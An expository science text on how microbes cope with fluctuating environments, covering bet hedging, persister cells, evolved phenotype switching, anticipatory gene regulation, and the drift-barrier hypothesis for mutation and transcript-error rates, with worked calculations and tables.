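Bergstrom and Lachmann define the value of a cue as the most fitness an organism could give up to get it without being selected against. They measure fitness by the logarithm of growth, so one extra doubling per round is worth one bit. In the simplest case, where organisms with the wrong phenotype always die, the value of a cue equals the information it carries about the environment, no matter how many offspring the survivors have. In other cases, the value can't exceed this information.

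The bacteria show why the value can be lower. With one bad round in five, knowing the type of each round in advance provides 0.72 bits. Perfect sensing raises growth from 1.58-fold to 2.41-fold per round, a gain of only 0.60 doublings. Not knowing the type of round harms the bacteria less than in the simplest case, because a cell that stays dormant in a good round only misses a chance to grow.

Suppose that all the cells receive the same cue and that it is right 90 percent of the time, in good and bad rounds alike. If every cell followed it, the population would die out the first time the cue failed to indicate a bad round, which happens in about one round in fifty. The best strategy here combines sensing with bet hedging. All the cells stay dormant when the cue indicates a bad round, but only 96 percent grow when it indicates a good one. The population then multiplies by 2.03 per round.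 That is 0.36 doublings per round more than without a cue, almost exactly the information in the cue.

The limit applies to a cue that all the cells share. If each cell had its own sensor and erred independently, 10 percent of the cells would wrongly stay dormant in each good round, and only 10 percent would wrongly grow in each bad one. The population would multiply by 2.23 per round even if every cell followed its sensor. Independent errors are a form of hedging, so a cell with a noisy sensor may need no separate mechanism to produce variety.

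More information also brings diminishing gains. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, modeled two environments and two phenotypes. They found that each additional bit raised fitness by less when the population already had a lot of information, as long as the overall frequencies of the environments and phenotypes stayed the same. Any gain also has to outweigh the fitness lost by obtaining the information and waiting for it. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) treated it as an open question whether real bacteria can reach the greatest advantage the theory allows.

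### Cells that stop growing before the danger comes

A few cells in a bacterial population often survive an antibiotic that kills the rest, even though they carry no resistance mutation. When these survivors, called persisters, regrow, their descendants are as sensitive to the drug as the original population was. The persisters might have been dormant before the drug arrived, or they might have responded to it.

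Balaban, Merrin and colleagues (2004), in *Bacterial Persistence as a Phenotypic Switch*, followed single *E. coli* cells and their descendants in tiny channels before and during antibiotic treatment. The cells that survived, called persisters, were already growing more slowly than the others before treatment. Cells switched into and out of this state, apparently at random. A news report in Genome Biology (2004) quotes Balaban as saying that the group didn't know of a specific mechanism for the switch.

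Bet hedging predicts this pattern, and it can protect a population while barely slowing its growth. If one cell in 100,000 is dormant, the population loses about a thousandth of a percent of its growth. If an antibiotic then kills all the other cells, the survivors need 17 doublings to restore the population.

The experiment doesn't show that selection favoured the switch for this reason. Kussell and Leibler pointed out that there was little direct evidence of how often wild *E. coli* encounters antibiotics, so nobody could compare the switching rate with the optimal rate. Slow growth also doesn't explain all survival. In the rich-medium experiments of Miyahara and colleagues, most of the cells that survived ampicillin had been growing normally.

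### Testing the switching rate

In 2008, Murat Acar and colleagues used baker's yeast to test whether the better switching rate depends on how often the environment changes. They altered the genes for digesting the sugar galactose so that cells switched at random between two phenotypes, each growing faster than the other in one of two environments. They made one strain that switched often and one that switched rarely. The fast-switching strain grew more than the slow-switching one when the environment changed often, but less when it changed rarely.

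These results support the theory's main prediction about switching rates. But the researchers built both the switch and the environments to suit the question, so the experiment shows what selection would favour in such conditions, not that wild yeast evolved its variability this way.

### A switch that evolved from scratch

In 2009, Hubertus Beaumont, Paul Rainey and colleagues saw random switching evolve in bacteria that had shown no sign of it. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure, which the team modelled on how an immune system attacks whichever variant of a microbe has become common.

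The researchers started 12 lines of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in still broth. After three days, they spread the cells on plates and examined the colonies' shapes. They discarded every colony that looked like the line's founder, picked one colony of the most common new type, and used it to start a culture in shaken broth. Three days later, they again discarded the founding type, picked a new one, and returned it to still broth. In two of the 12 lines, bacteria that switched at random between two colony types appeared in the ninth round.

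Both parts of the procedure probably favored switching. Discarding the founding type meant that a line survived only if it produced cells that looked different. An ordinary line had to wait for a rare mutation to do this, while a switching line did it all the time. Restarting from one colony also removed much of the penalty for switching. A switching line grows more slowly because some of its cells don't suit the current conditions, but it can still found the next culture if it produces the most common new type.

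Rainey and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment alone doesn't prove this explanation. Later simulations by Libby and Rainey supported it. In these simulations, switchers could still invade when discarding was less strict and more cells founded each new culture. The variants also didn't need to be well suited to their conditions, as long as they differed from the type that had just become common.

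Alternating the conditions may not be enough for switching to evolve. Rainey and colleagues describe how another group put *Salmonella* through seven rounds of alternating selection on gene activity. The group identified some unusually noisy genes, but no new switching type evolved. Seven rounds may have been too few, since the *Pseudomonas* switchers appeared only in the ninth.

In *Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution of Colony*, Gallie, Libby and colleagues (2015) studied one of the two lines, which had acquired nine mutations. The last mutation changed one DNA letter in *carB*, a gene for an enzyme that helps make the building blocks of DNA and RNA. This mutation alone caused switching when the researchers put it into the original ancestor.

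The change weakens the enzyme, so the cell has less UTP, a compound it can use to make either DNA and RNA or a slimy capsule. Cells with slightly less UTP than the others build the capsule. The ancestor already had this branch point, and the mutation brought cells close enough to it for chance differences to decide the outcome. A random switch can come from damage to an ordinary enzyme, whereas a new sensor would have to detect a useful signal and respond to it correctly.

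The mutation slows growth, and the fitness measurements indicated that it could spread only because earlier mutations had left the mutant's immediate ancestor less fit than the original strain.

### Yeast that never restarts

In the cases so far, some cells prepare for harsh conditions. In yeast, some cells can instead keep growing fast and give up any chance of growing after conditions change. In *A putative bet hedging strategy buffers budding yeast against environmental instability*, Bagamery, Justman and colleagues (2020) took glucose away from growing yeast and found two groups of cells that differed in their ability to switch from fermentation to respiration.

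George, Wingreen and Reddy (2025), in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy*, describe a similar split when yeast moves from glucose to the sugar maltose. "Recoverers" start growing again after a few hours. "Arresters" stay inactive for the whole experiment (about 24 hours) and resume growing only when glucose returns. Measurements suggest that arresters grow faster before the switch, consistent with the trade-off between growth and lag seen in bacteria.

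A small calculation shows how including cells that can't use an available food can help a population. Suppose each cycle has ten hours on glucose, where arresters grow at 0.5 per hour and recoverers at 0.4, and then a period on maltose, when recoverers multiply fourfold and arresters don't multiply. As in the model, assume that cells adjust their phenotypes quickly enough on glucose to keep the mixture constant.

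| Population | Growth over one cycle |
|---|---|
| All arresters | 148-fold |
| All recoverers | 218-fold |
| One third arresters, two thirds recoverers | 229-fold |
| All intermediate, 2.5-fold growth on maltose | 225-fold |
| All intermediate, 3-fold growth on maltose | 270-fold |

The mixture beats both pure populations because the first recoverers add more to long-run growth than the last ones. But the last two rows, for cells that grow at 0.45 per hour on glucose, show that a good enough compromise beats the mixture. Which is better depends on how steeply growth on glucose falls as cells shorten their lag.

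George and colleagues searched over a continuous range of such compromises, with the yeast spending random lengths of time on each food. The best population never had more than two phenotypes, and when it had two, one was always a complete arrester. It was best for all the cells to be arresters if the yeast nearly always had glucose, for all to be recoverers if it spent most of its time on maltose, and for the population to be mixed in between.

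The model also predicts how the share of recoverers changes with the length of their lag. Existing data from wild and evolved yeast agree with this prediction. That agreement is better evidence for bet hedging than the mere presence of two groups. But the data didn't come from experiments designed to test the prediction, and the predicted benefit depends on how often wild yeast changes foods.

### Small populations play safer

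The geometric mean predicts which strategy wins in a population large enough never to die out by chance. In a small population, the number of dormant cells also varies. If ten of the bacteria from the first example each have a 70 percent chance of growing in a round, there is a 2.8 percent chance that all ten grow, leaving no dormant cells to survive a bad round. If each has a 50 percent chance of growing, that falls to 0.1 percent. The safer strategy reduces growth from 1.58 to 1.52 per round but makes extinction in a bad round about 29 times less likely.

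*Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulates populations in which such strategies evolve. One phenotype multiplied fast in good conditions and died fast in bad ones, while the other did both slowly. Long-run growth was highest when about 80 percent of newborns had the fast phenotype, and extinction was rarest when almost none did. Populations limited to 100 individuals evolved a share of fast newborns between these two values. Larger populations came close to the share that maximised growth, and smaller ones evolved safer strategies.

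Population size matters because a small difference in growth rate compounds until one strategy replaces the other, while a larger population takes longer to die out during a run of bad conditions. Part of the shift towards safety, however, comes from how the researchers averaged their results. When a simulated population died out, they started a new one, and their averages covered all the populations in sequence. Populations with safe strategies lasted longer, so those strategies counted for more, which has little to do with competition between neighbours. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues suggest testing the prediction with bacteria.

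### Noise or strategy?

Variation among genetically identical cells is common and doesn't by itself show bet hedging. Rainey and colleagues point out that variation from molecular noise needs no evolutionary explanation, although selection may make use of it.

Andrew Simons proposed a scale of evidence in 2011, which *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* summarises. It has six levels, from weakest to strongest:

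1. Researchers have described a trait that could be a hedge.
2. They have measured how the relevant part of the environment varies.
3. They have shown that the amount of variety depends on genes.
4. They have found that the different phenotypes differ in fitness.
5. They have shown by experiment that the variety raises geometric-mean fitness in a changing environment.
6. They have found that the amount of variety matches the predicted best amount.

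The fruit fly study claims to reach only the first three levels, despite its title. It found that flies vary in how strongly light attracts them, and that strains from Finland and Kenya differ in how much they vary. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland. The study only speculates that a fly's light preference affects its fitness.

Acar and colleagues reached the fifth level, but with an engineered switch. The persister experiments identified a plausible hedge with a clear benefit under antibiotics, but a sixth-level test would require knowing how often bacteria encounter antibiotics in the wild.

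Even seed dormancy, the textbook example of bet hedging, doesn't always meet the criteria for it. Ecologists monitored 20 populations of the Californian annual *Clarkia xantiana* for 15 years and ran field germination experiments for three years. They didn't find consistent evidence of bet hedging, or of the expected trade-off between average fitness and geometric mean fitness. Delayed germination raised long-term fitness in only seven populations. In the others, dormancy might have a different benefit, such as reducing competition among seedlings from the same plant, or it might have none.

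## Can microbes prepare for a change before it comes?

In a direct response, the signal is the new condition itself, so a cell can react only after the condition has arrived. Lactose, for example, switches on the genes for digesting it, and the cell can hardly use the sugar until it has made the proteins they encode.

A circadian clock lets microbes avoid the delay when a change comes every day. It is an internal cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step, though it also runs without outside signals. In cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, the clock raises production of photosynthetic proteins just before dawn, according to *Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock* (2026). Some cyanobacteria also fix nitrogen, using an enzyme that oxygen from photosynthesis would inhibit. Nguyen and colleagues report that the nitrogen fixers make more of this enzyme just before dark.

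Other changes happen at irregular times but tend to follow one another. In anticipatory regulation, a cell responds to one condition by preparing for a different one that usually comes next. For example, a bacterium on someone's hand cannot predict when it will reach the mouth, but once there, it meets a series of conditions in a fairly regular order.

Anticipatory regulation is a form of feedforward. The heat-shock response also uses feedforward, through its heat-sensitive RNA, but heat unfolds proteins directly, so the connection between the two holds anywhere. Lactose, however, doesn't produce maltose, which follows it only because of where the two sugars occur in the gut.

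### When preparing pays

Suppose that a later condition follows a cue with probability *p*. Preparing for it has a cost *c* every time the cue appears and brings a benefit *b* only if the condition arrives. Preparing pays on average if

*p* × *b* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*b*

The loss and gain from preparing can both be measured in minutes of growth. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* reports that *E. coli* encounters maltose about three hours after lactose. If the extra proteins slow growth by 1 percent during those three hours, the cell loses 1.8 minutes of growth. If preparing then shortens the lag on maltose by 20 minutes, it is worthwhile as long as maltose follows lactose more than 9 percent of the time. If maltose took 30 hours to arrive, the loss would be 18 minutes, and maltose would have to follow more than 90 percent of the time.

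The cue also has to change what the cell should do. If maltose turned up in 20 percent of all three-hour periods, with or without lactose, the cell would do better to keep the proteins ready all the time. In this example, it should wait for lactose only if the chance of maltose is above 9 percent after lactose and below 9 percent otherwise.

The rule works when an unprepared cell only loses time. If the change kills unprepared cells, a population that always relies on an imperfect cue can die out, as in the earlier example of dormant bacteria. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues, 2012) models how a response that cells express only with some probability can evolve under such conditions.

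### Lactose before maltose

Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, looked for anticipation in *E. coli* and yeast. They found that lactose also weakly switches on the *E. coli* genes for digesting maltose, but maltose has no such effect on the lactose genes.

To test whether the shared activation was useful, the researchers measured growth. Zimmer reports in *Microcosm Week: How E. coli Sees the Future* that bacteria first exposed to lactose grew faster on maltose than bacteria exposed only to maltose. Other sugars didn't give this advantage, and maltose didn't speed up later growth on lactose.

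The last test used bacteria that had evolved for about 500 generations with plenty of lactose and no maltose. Lactose no longer switched on their maltose genes, although maltose still did. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. If one cell in a million lost the response to lactose by mutation in each generation, and the loss didn't affect growth, only about one cell in 2,000 would lack the response after 500 generations. Selection probably removed it, either because the unneeded proteins slowed growth or because a mutation that helped in some other way also disabled the response.

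The yeast experiments concerned the stresses of winemaking. As fermentation proceeds, heat and alcohol build up, and sugar and acidity change. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Bacteria can plan ahead* (2009), heat switches on yeast genes for dealing with the next stage. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* adds that early stresses make yeast resistant to later ones, but not vice versa.

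### Warmth before low oxygen

In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, published a year earlier, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) tested a different pair of conditions. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, it warms up immediately, then runs low on oxygen as it moves down the gut. If it uses warmth as a cue for the coming loss of oxygen, warming should trigger some of the same changes as low oxygen does, even while oxygen is plentiful.

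The researchers first used simulations to test whether networks of genes and proteins could evolve to predict changes. In the hardest case they describe, food appeared shortly after either of two signals but not after both together. One network evolved to make its food-harvesting protein at the right times. Only 11 of its 31 connections were essential for this.

They then warmed real bacteria from 25 to 37°C in well-oxygenated vessels and measured gene activity across the genome. The cells turned down genes for respiration with oxygen and turned up an enzyme complex suited to low oxygen. Across all genes, the changes had a correlation of 0.39 with those that followed a drop in oxygen. The responses to salt stress and ultraviolet light had correlations of only 0.11 and −0.06 with the response to low oxygen, so a general stress response can't explain much of the similarity between the effects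 of warming and low oxygen.

To find out whether the cell's chemistry forces the two responses together, they reversed the natural order. In the new environment, oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did and fell 40 minutes after the temperature fell. Within 42 cycles, or fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase had sped up by more than half. The evolved cells gained most just after oxygen rose, when the old link would have done the most harm. The correlation between the two responses had also weakened:

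| Time after warming | Ancestor | Evolved strain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 44 minutes | 0.39 | 0.06 |

So the link isn't a chemical necessity, but that doesn't show it is an adaptation for predicting low oxygen. The evidence for prediction is weaker here than for the two sugars. The paper reports no test of whether warming helps cells cope with a later fall in oxygen. A drop in oxygen also switched on heat-shock genes, which can't be preparation because the warmth comes before the drop. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that *E. coli* also uses the two signals together to recognise its current surroundings.

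### Short days before cold

Some bacteria combine an internal clock with an environmental cue. Jabbur and Johnson (2025), in *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?*, explain that the shortest day of the year comes about one month before the coldest air and two months before the coldest water. Plants and animals use day length to time flowering and hibernation. Biologists had hardly considered that bacteria might also use day length to prepare for a season, because a bacterium may divide many times before the season changes.

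Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson (2024), in *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, kept the cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus* at a constant 30°C for eight days, with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day, and then put the cells on ice. The cells from short days survived two to three times as well as the others. Deleting the three clock genes removed the difference. Short-day cells also did better than long-day cells under dimmer and brighter lamps, so the total amount of light didn't explain the difference.

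Short days changed the fats in the cells' membranes about as much as a day at 20°C did, in a way that keeps membranes fluid in the cold. A single short day had no effect on survival. The full response took at least four short days, which spanned about three generations, so the cells that met the cold were prepared partly by short days their ancestors had experienced. Requiring several short days may protect against false alarms. Jabbur and Johnson speculate that an early version of the mechanism measured stored energy instead of time, in which case one cloudy summer day would have had the same effect as a winter day.

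So far, this evidence comes from one bacterial species, and nobody knows how the cells count the days. The experiments measured survival on ice, so it is still unclear how much the response adds to growth over a whole year.

### How a population can learn a sequence

In these experiments, mutations changed the connections between genes, and selection kept the changes that suited the habitat. No single cell learned that one condition follows another. In *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments*, Omer, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025) worked out what mutation and selection should produce when several foods could come next.

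In their model, a cell devotes part of its metabolic protein to its current food and divides the rest among foods that might follow. The less it has prepared for the next food, the longer its lag:

lag = minimum lag − τ × ln(*q*)

Here *q* is the share of preparation devoted to the food that actually came, and τ is a time that reflects how slowly the cell adjusts. When the foods are otherwise equivalent, evolution brings each food's share to the probability that it comes next. If maltose follows lactose 80 percent of the time, a cell on lactose should devote 80 percent of its preparation to maltose.

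The average lag then exceeds the minimum by τ times the entropy of the next food, a measure of how unpredictable that food is. Prediction therefore helps only to the extent that the environment has a pattern. The table gives the average extra lag when τ is two hours and the three possible foods have probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent. In the last column, the most common food and one of the rare ones have swapped probabilities.

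| How cells divide their preparation | Usual pattern | After the pattern changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among the three foods | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| In proportion to the usual pattern | 1.3 hours | 4.2 hours |

A cell that matches the usual pattern saves almost an hour per change of food but loses two hours per change if the pattern shifts. Both types are hedged designs because they give up some growth to prepare for other foods, but the second type is also finely tuned to the order of the foods.

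Omer and colleagues show that the population average approaches the best division by steadily reducing a standard measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities, so they call the process learning. They assume that mutations can set each share independently and that the necessary regulation uses none of the cell's resources. Real cells have a limited number of regulators, so they probably can't match a complicated pattern this well.

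### Better control, with a new weakness

The limits on feedback in glycolysis apply to a controller that reacts only after ATP has changed. An earlier cue can let the cell reduce the disturbance before feedback responds. In the two-variable model with *h* = 3, a lasting 10 percent rise in demand lowers ATP by 5 percent. If a cue beforehand leads the cell to postpone other work that makes up 8 percent of the original demand, the net rise is 2 percent and ATP falls by only 1 percent.

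The cell has improved its control by using information that Bode's theorem leaves out, and the theorem still holds for the feedback loop. ATP still changes by half of any lasting disturbance that gets through, and the loop's sensitivity function is unchanged at every frequency.

A false alarm produces an error that a purely reactive cell would avoid. If the cell postpones the work and the extra demand never comes, ATP rises by 4 percent. Feedback can correct part of this error but can't prevent it, because the cell acts before it can measure any result.

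This weakness can extend to much of the genome. Price, Deutschbauer and colleagues (2013), in *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria*, point out that only about 4 percent of a typical bacterium's proteins are predicted to regulate genes. They therefore propose that most genes respond to signals not directly connected to their function. This works in the wild if the signal and the need usually occur together, but it may fail in a laboratory that separates them. In the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis*, 24 percent of the genes they could test were harmful in some laboratory conditions, and the cells showed no significant tendency to turn a gene down when it was harmful.

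Bacteria can lose a misleading link quickly, as the experiment with the reversed environment showed, but the speed depends on how often the link does harm. *E. coli* went through 42 cycles of warming and cooling in that experiment. A lineage that faces winter once a year would take 42 years to go through as many cycles, however often its cells divide. Climate change is now altering the temperatures that go with a given day length. Jabbur and colleagues think cyanobacteria may evolve fast enough to keep up, while organisms with longer generations may not.

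### Preparation or accident?

A cell exposed to one stress often becomes more resistant to another, which biologists call cross-protection. This can happen without any history of one stress following the other. Heat, for instance, makes yeast cells produce more reactive oxygen compounds, so a cell that defends itself against those compounds during a heat shock may only be repairing current damage. If an oxidising poison arrives next, these defences will look like preparation for it.

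There is no reason to expect accidental cross-protection to match the order of events in the wild. Several tests can therefore help distinguish it from anticipation, although the four main cases have passed different ones. A dash means that the test doesn't apply or that the sources above don't report one.

| First condition and later one | First helps with the later one | Works in one direction only | Specific to the first condition | Weakens when the pairing ends |
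|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactose, maltose (*E. coli*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early and late fermentation stresses (yeast) | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Warmth, low oxygen (*E. coli*) | – | No | Largely | Yes |
| Short days, cold (cyanobacteria) | Yes | – | Partly | – |

The evidence for preparation is strongest for the sugars. A one-way effect alone is less convincing in yeast, because a stress that does many kinds of damage could switch on broad defences while a milder one switches on only a few. The cyanobacteria also show signs of a shared stress pathway, since genes that became more active in short days tended to do the same under cold or salt stress. Jabbur and colleagues propose that the seasonal response grew out of older stress responses.

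But shared damage can't be the whole explanation in yeasts. *Thoughts on the evolution of Core Environmental Responses in yeasts* notes that heat switches on the defence against oxidative stress in baker's yeast but not in the fungus *Candida albicans*. Glucose strengthens that defence in *C. albicans*, and *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance* (2023) presents this as an anticipatory response that helps the fungus during infections that spread through the body.

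The two explanations are also compatible, because a link can first arise by accident and selection can then keep it where it is useful. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* (2022) treats anticipation as a form of crosstalk, which is common in cells and occurs when the regulators of one set of genes incidentally activate another set.

It isn't clear how often selection has kept such links. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* (2022) counted only two earlier studies reporting anticipation in *E. coli*, and Price and colleagues found little evidence of it in *Shewanella*. Those results may partly reflect how little biologists know about the order of events in most microbes' habitats, since an experimenter who doesn't know which event usually follows another can easily test the wrong pair.

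## How weak can selection be before chance overrides it?

An accidental link between two responses can last because it is useful, or because it does too little harm for selection to remove it. The amount of harm that can escape selection depends on population size.

### The odds for a single mutation

Chance eliminates most new mutations within a few generations, even helpful ones. The probability that a mutation instead spreads to the whole population is its fixation probability. For a neutral mutation, one with no effect on fitness, it is 1/*N* in an idealised population of *N* cells, because the whole population eventually descends from one of today's cells and each is equally likely to be that ancestor. For a mutation with a small advantage *s* per generation, the standard approximation is

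*P* = (1 − *e*<sup>−2*s*</sup>)/(1 − *e*<sup>−2*Ns*</sup>)

Real populations usually undergo more drift than their numbers suggest, for instance because they sometimes crash. Biologists therefore use the effective population size *N*<sub>e</sub>, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. Compared with a neutral mutation, a mutation with advantage *s* is

2*N*<sub>e</sub>*s*/(1 − *e*<sup>−2*N*<sub>e</sub>*s*</sup>)

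times as likely to fix.

A mutation with an advantage *s* of one in ten million is only about 1 percent more likely to fix than a neutral one if *N*<sub>e</sub> is 100,000 (2*N*<sub>e</sub>*s* = 0.02), but 200 times as likely if *N*<sub>e</sub> is one billion. The table shows how the chance of fixation changes as the advantage passes 1/*N*<sub>e</sub>.

| Size of the effect, as a multiple of 1/*N*<sub>e</sub> | Helpful mutation, relative to neutral | Equally harmful mutation, relative to neutral |
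|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.00000004 |

When a mutation's effect on fitness is well below 1/*N*<sub>e</sub>, where *N*<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size, harmful mutations spread almost as often as helpful ones. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, put *N*<sub>e</sub> between about 10,000 and one billion across the tree of life. A fitness difference of one part in a million can therefore matter a great deal in bacteria but hardly at all in mammals.

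### A barrier to refinement

The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch argued that this threshold limits how good a cell's parts can become, an idea called the drift-barrier hypothesis. If a process's errors slow growth by 1 percent, and each helpful mutation removes a tenth of the remaining errors, the first mutation improves growth by 0.1 percent and each later one helps a tenth less than the one before. After about 44 improvements, the next would add only one part in 100,000, and a population with an *N*<sub>e</sub> of 100,000 can hardly go further. A population with an *N*<sub>e</sub> of one billion can continue for about 131 improvements. In both cases, the remaining errors reduce fitness by about 10/*N*<sub>e</sub>.

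The population doesn't stay there, because most mutations that affect a refined process make it worse. A helpful mutation is *e*<sup>2*N*<sub>e</sub>*s*</sup> times as likely to fix as the mutation that reverses it. If harmful mutations arise 100 times as often as helpful ones, gains and losses balance when this factor is 100, at an advantage of about 2.3/*N*<sub>e</sub>. The trait fluctuates around that point as slightly harmful mutations fix and later helpful ones compensate for them.

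Lynch and Menor calculated how far a trait deviates from an intermediate optimum in an asexual species. Suppose 10,000 sites in the genome each add either one unit or nothing to the trait, mutations in both directions are equally common, and being one unit from the optimum lowers fitness by one part in ten million. By their formula, the population average lies about 4 units from the optimum if *N*<sub>e</sub> is 100,000, and about 0.04 units if *N*<sub>e</sub> is one billion.

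Two species can therefore differ in a trait even if selection on both has been identical. In *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, Lynch (2018) proposes using such models as a baseline, so that biologists look for an adaptive explanation only when a difference exceeds what drift and mutation would produce.

### Evidence from mutation rates

The best evidence for the drift barrier comes from how accurately organisms copy their DNA. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection should lower the mutation rate as far as it can. A gene variant that raises the rate, called a mutator, does harm through the mutations it causes. In an asexual species, the mutator stays with those mutations, and the long-run loss of fitness roughly equals the number of extra harmful mutations per genome per generation. In a sexual species, the mutator and its mutations soon separate.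 Selection against the mutator then reflects only about one generation's worth of new mutations, according to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*.

Mutation rates range from about one per 100 billion DNA letters per generation in some microbes to about one per 100 million in large animals. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) found that the rate falls as *N*<sub>e</sub> and the amount of coding DNA rise. More coding DNA makes a mutator more harmful because more of the mutations it causes can disrupt genes. *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* reports the same pattern within all major groups of organisms.

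In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022) kept *E. coli* for 1,000 days at three population sizes, using daily dilutions that gave an *N*<sub>e</sub> of about 2.5 billion, 7.5 million or 1,300. In populations with normal DNA repair, the rate of single-letter mutations showed no significant change at the largest size, but rose 1.3-fold at the middle size and 1.5-fold at the smallest. Other populations started with broken DNA repair and a mutation rate about 70 times as high. At the smallest size, their rate fell by 42 percent.

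The rule of 10/*N*<sub>e</sub> explains both results at the smallest population size, where it gives a barrier of about 0.008 harmful mutations per genome per generation. Normal cells have at most about 0.0016, too few for selection to keep their mutation rate from rising, while the cells with broken repair had about 0.11, enough for selection to act on. The rule doesn't explain the result at the middle size. The barrier there is about one in a million, far below the rate in normal cells, yet the rate still rose. Mutators may have spread there along with helpful mutations in the same cells.

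### Errors in copying RNA

If drift limits the accuracy of DNA copying, it should also limit the accuracy of copying genes into RNA. Li, Baehr and colleagues (2025), in *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life*, measured errors in RNA by joining each RNA fragment into a circle and copying it repeatedly. An error in the original RNA appears in every copy, while a sequencing error appears in only one.

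Among 21 species, from bacteria to humans, the error rate varied only about fivefold, between roughly one and ten per million letters. Li and colleagues combined *N*<sub>e</sub>, the number and length of a species' genes, and the number of RNA copies per cell into one quantity. In the simplest drift-barrier model, the error rate should be inversely proportional to this quantity, which varies about 100,000-fold among single-celled species. In the fitted relation, the error rate fell only twofold over that range, and the relation explained about 20 percent of the variation. It was no longer statistically significant when one bacterium, *Mesoplasma florum*, was excluded.

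The simplest model therefore fails for this trait. Selection on RNA errors may be weak everywhere because ribosomes make far more mistakes. Ribosomes insert a wrong amino acid at roughly one position in 100 to 1,000, whereas RNA errors affect about one position in 50,000, so perfect RNA copying would remove at most about 2 percent of the errors in proteins. But that doesn't explain why such different species have evolved nearly the same RNA error rate.

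Li and colleagues also found little sign that cells copy their most active genes more carefully, and they attribute this to drift. A mutation that prevented all copying errors at a single letter would avert about seven errors per million copies. If such an error lowered fitness by 0.1 percent when present in every copy, the mutation's advantage would be at most seven parts per billion. Li and colleagues conclude that selection cannot act on so small an advantage, because no known species has an *N*<sub>e</sub> above one billion. This is slightly too strong, since at an *N*<sub>e</sub> of one billion the mutation would be 14 times as likely to fix as a neutral one. However, most species have a much smaller *N*<sub>e</sub>, and correct copies in the same cell probably reduce the advantage further.

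### Has any part of a cell reached its physical limit?

Li and colleagues state that nobody has yet found a cellular feature that selection has refined as far as physics allows. The argument is strong for DNA copying. The physical limit should be the same in every cell, so if most species had reached it, mutation rates wouldn't vary a thousandfold.

The claim is less secure as a generalization, because the paper doesn't survey other features. It fits the chemotaxis kinase, which receives only a small share of the available information. But biochemists have long regarded a few enzymes, including triosephosphate isomerase in glycolysis, as nearly perfect, because they convert their raw material almost as fast as diffusion delivers it. Even where a part falls short, drift may not be the cause, since a better version might use more protein or interfere with another task.

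### What else could set the mutation rate?

The relation between mutation rate and *N*<sub>e</sub> is hard to measure. Biologists usually estimate *N*<sub>e</sub> from the diversity of supposedly neutral DNA letters, which in a diploid species should equal 4*N*<sub>e</sub> times the mutation rate. In yeast, for example, two copies of the genome differ at 0.91 percent of such letters, and the mutation rate is 1.95 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, which gives an *N*<sub>e</sub> of about 12 million. Because this calculation divides by the mutation rate, overestimating the rate lowers the estimate of *N*<sub>e</sub>. Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, point out that such errors create a negative correlation between the two estimates even if the true values are uncorrelated.

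Neutral diversity varies only about a hundredfold among species, while mutation rates vary a thousandfold. Even without measurement error, dividing diversity by mutation rate to estimate *N*<sub>e</sub> therefore tends to produce a negative relation between *N*<sub>e</sub> and mutation rate, whatever limits diversity. That relation supports the drift barrier only if diversity reflects drift. Baehr and Call (2026), in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, note that the method gives some viruses about the same *N*<sub>e</sub> as humans. They instead predict mutation rates from coding genome size, body mass, generation time and temperature. Their model explained 93 percent of the variation among 19 organisms, or about 75 percent when each organism was predicted from the others. But several of these predictors vary with *N*<sub>e</sub>, so the model doesn't rule out drift.

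Liu and Zhang raise a more direct objection, that mutation rates are well above the barrier. The table uses their assumptions, including that each improvement lowers the mutation rate by a tenth. (For *E. coli*, they print a barrier of 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, but their formula gives the lower value below.)

| Species | *N*<sub>e</sub> | Barrier (mutations per functional genome per generation) | Observed rate | Observed rate divided by barrier |
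|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 400 million | 0.000000025 | 0.00083 | 33,000 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | 3,400 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 130 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 47 |
| Human | 10,000 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 19 |

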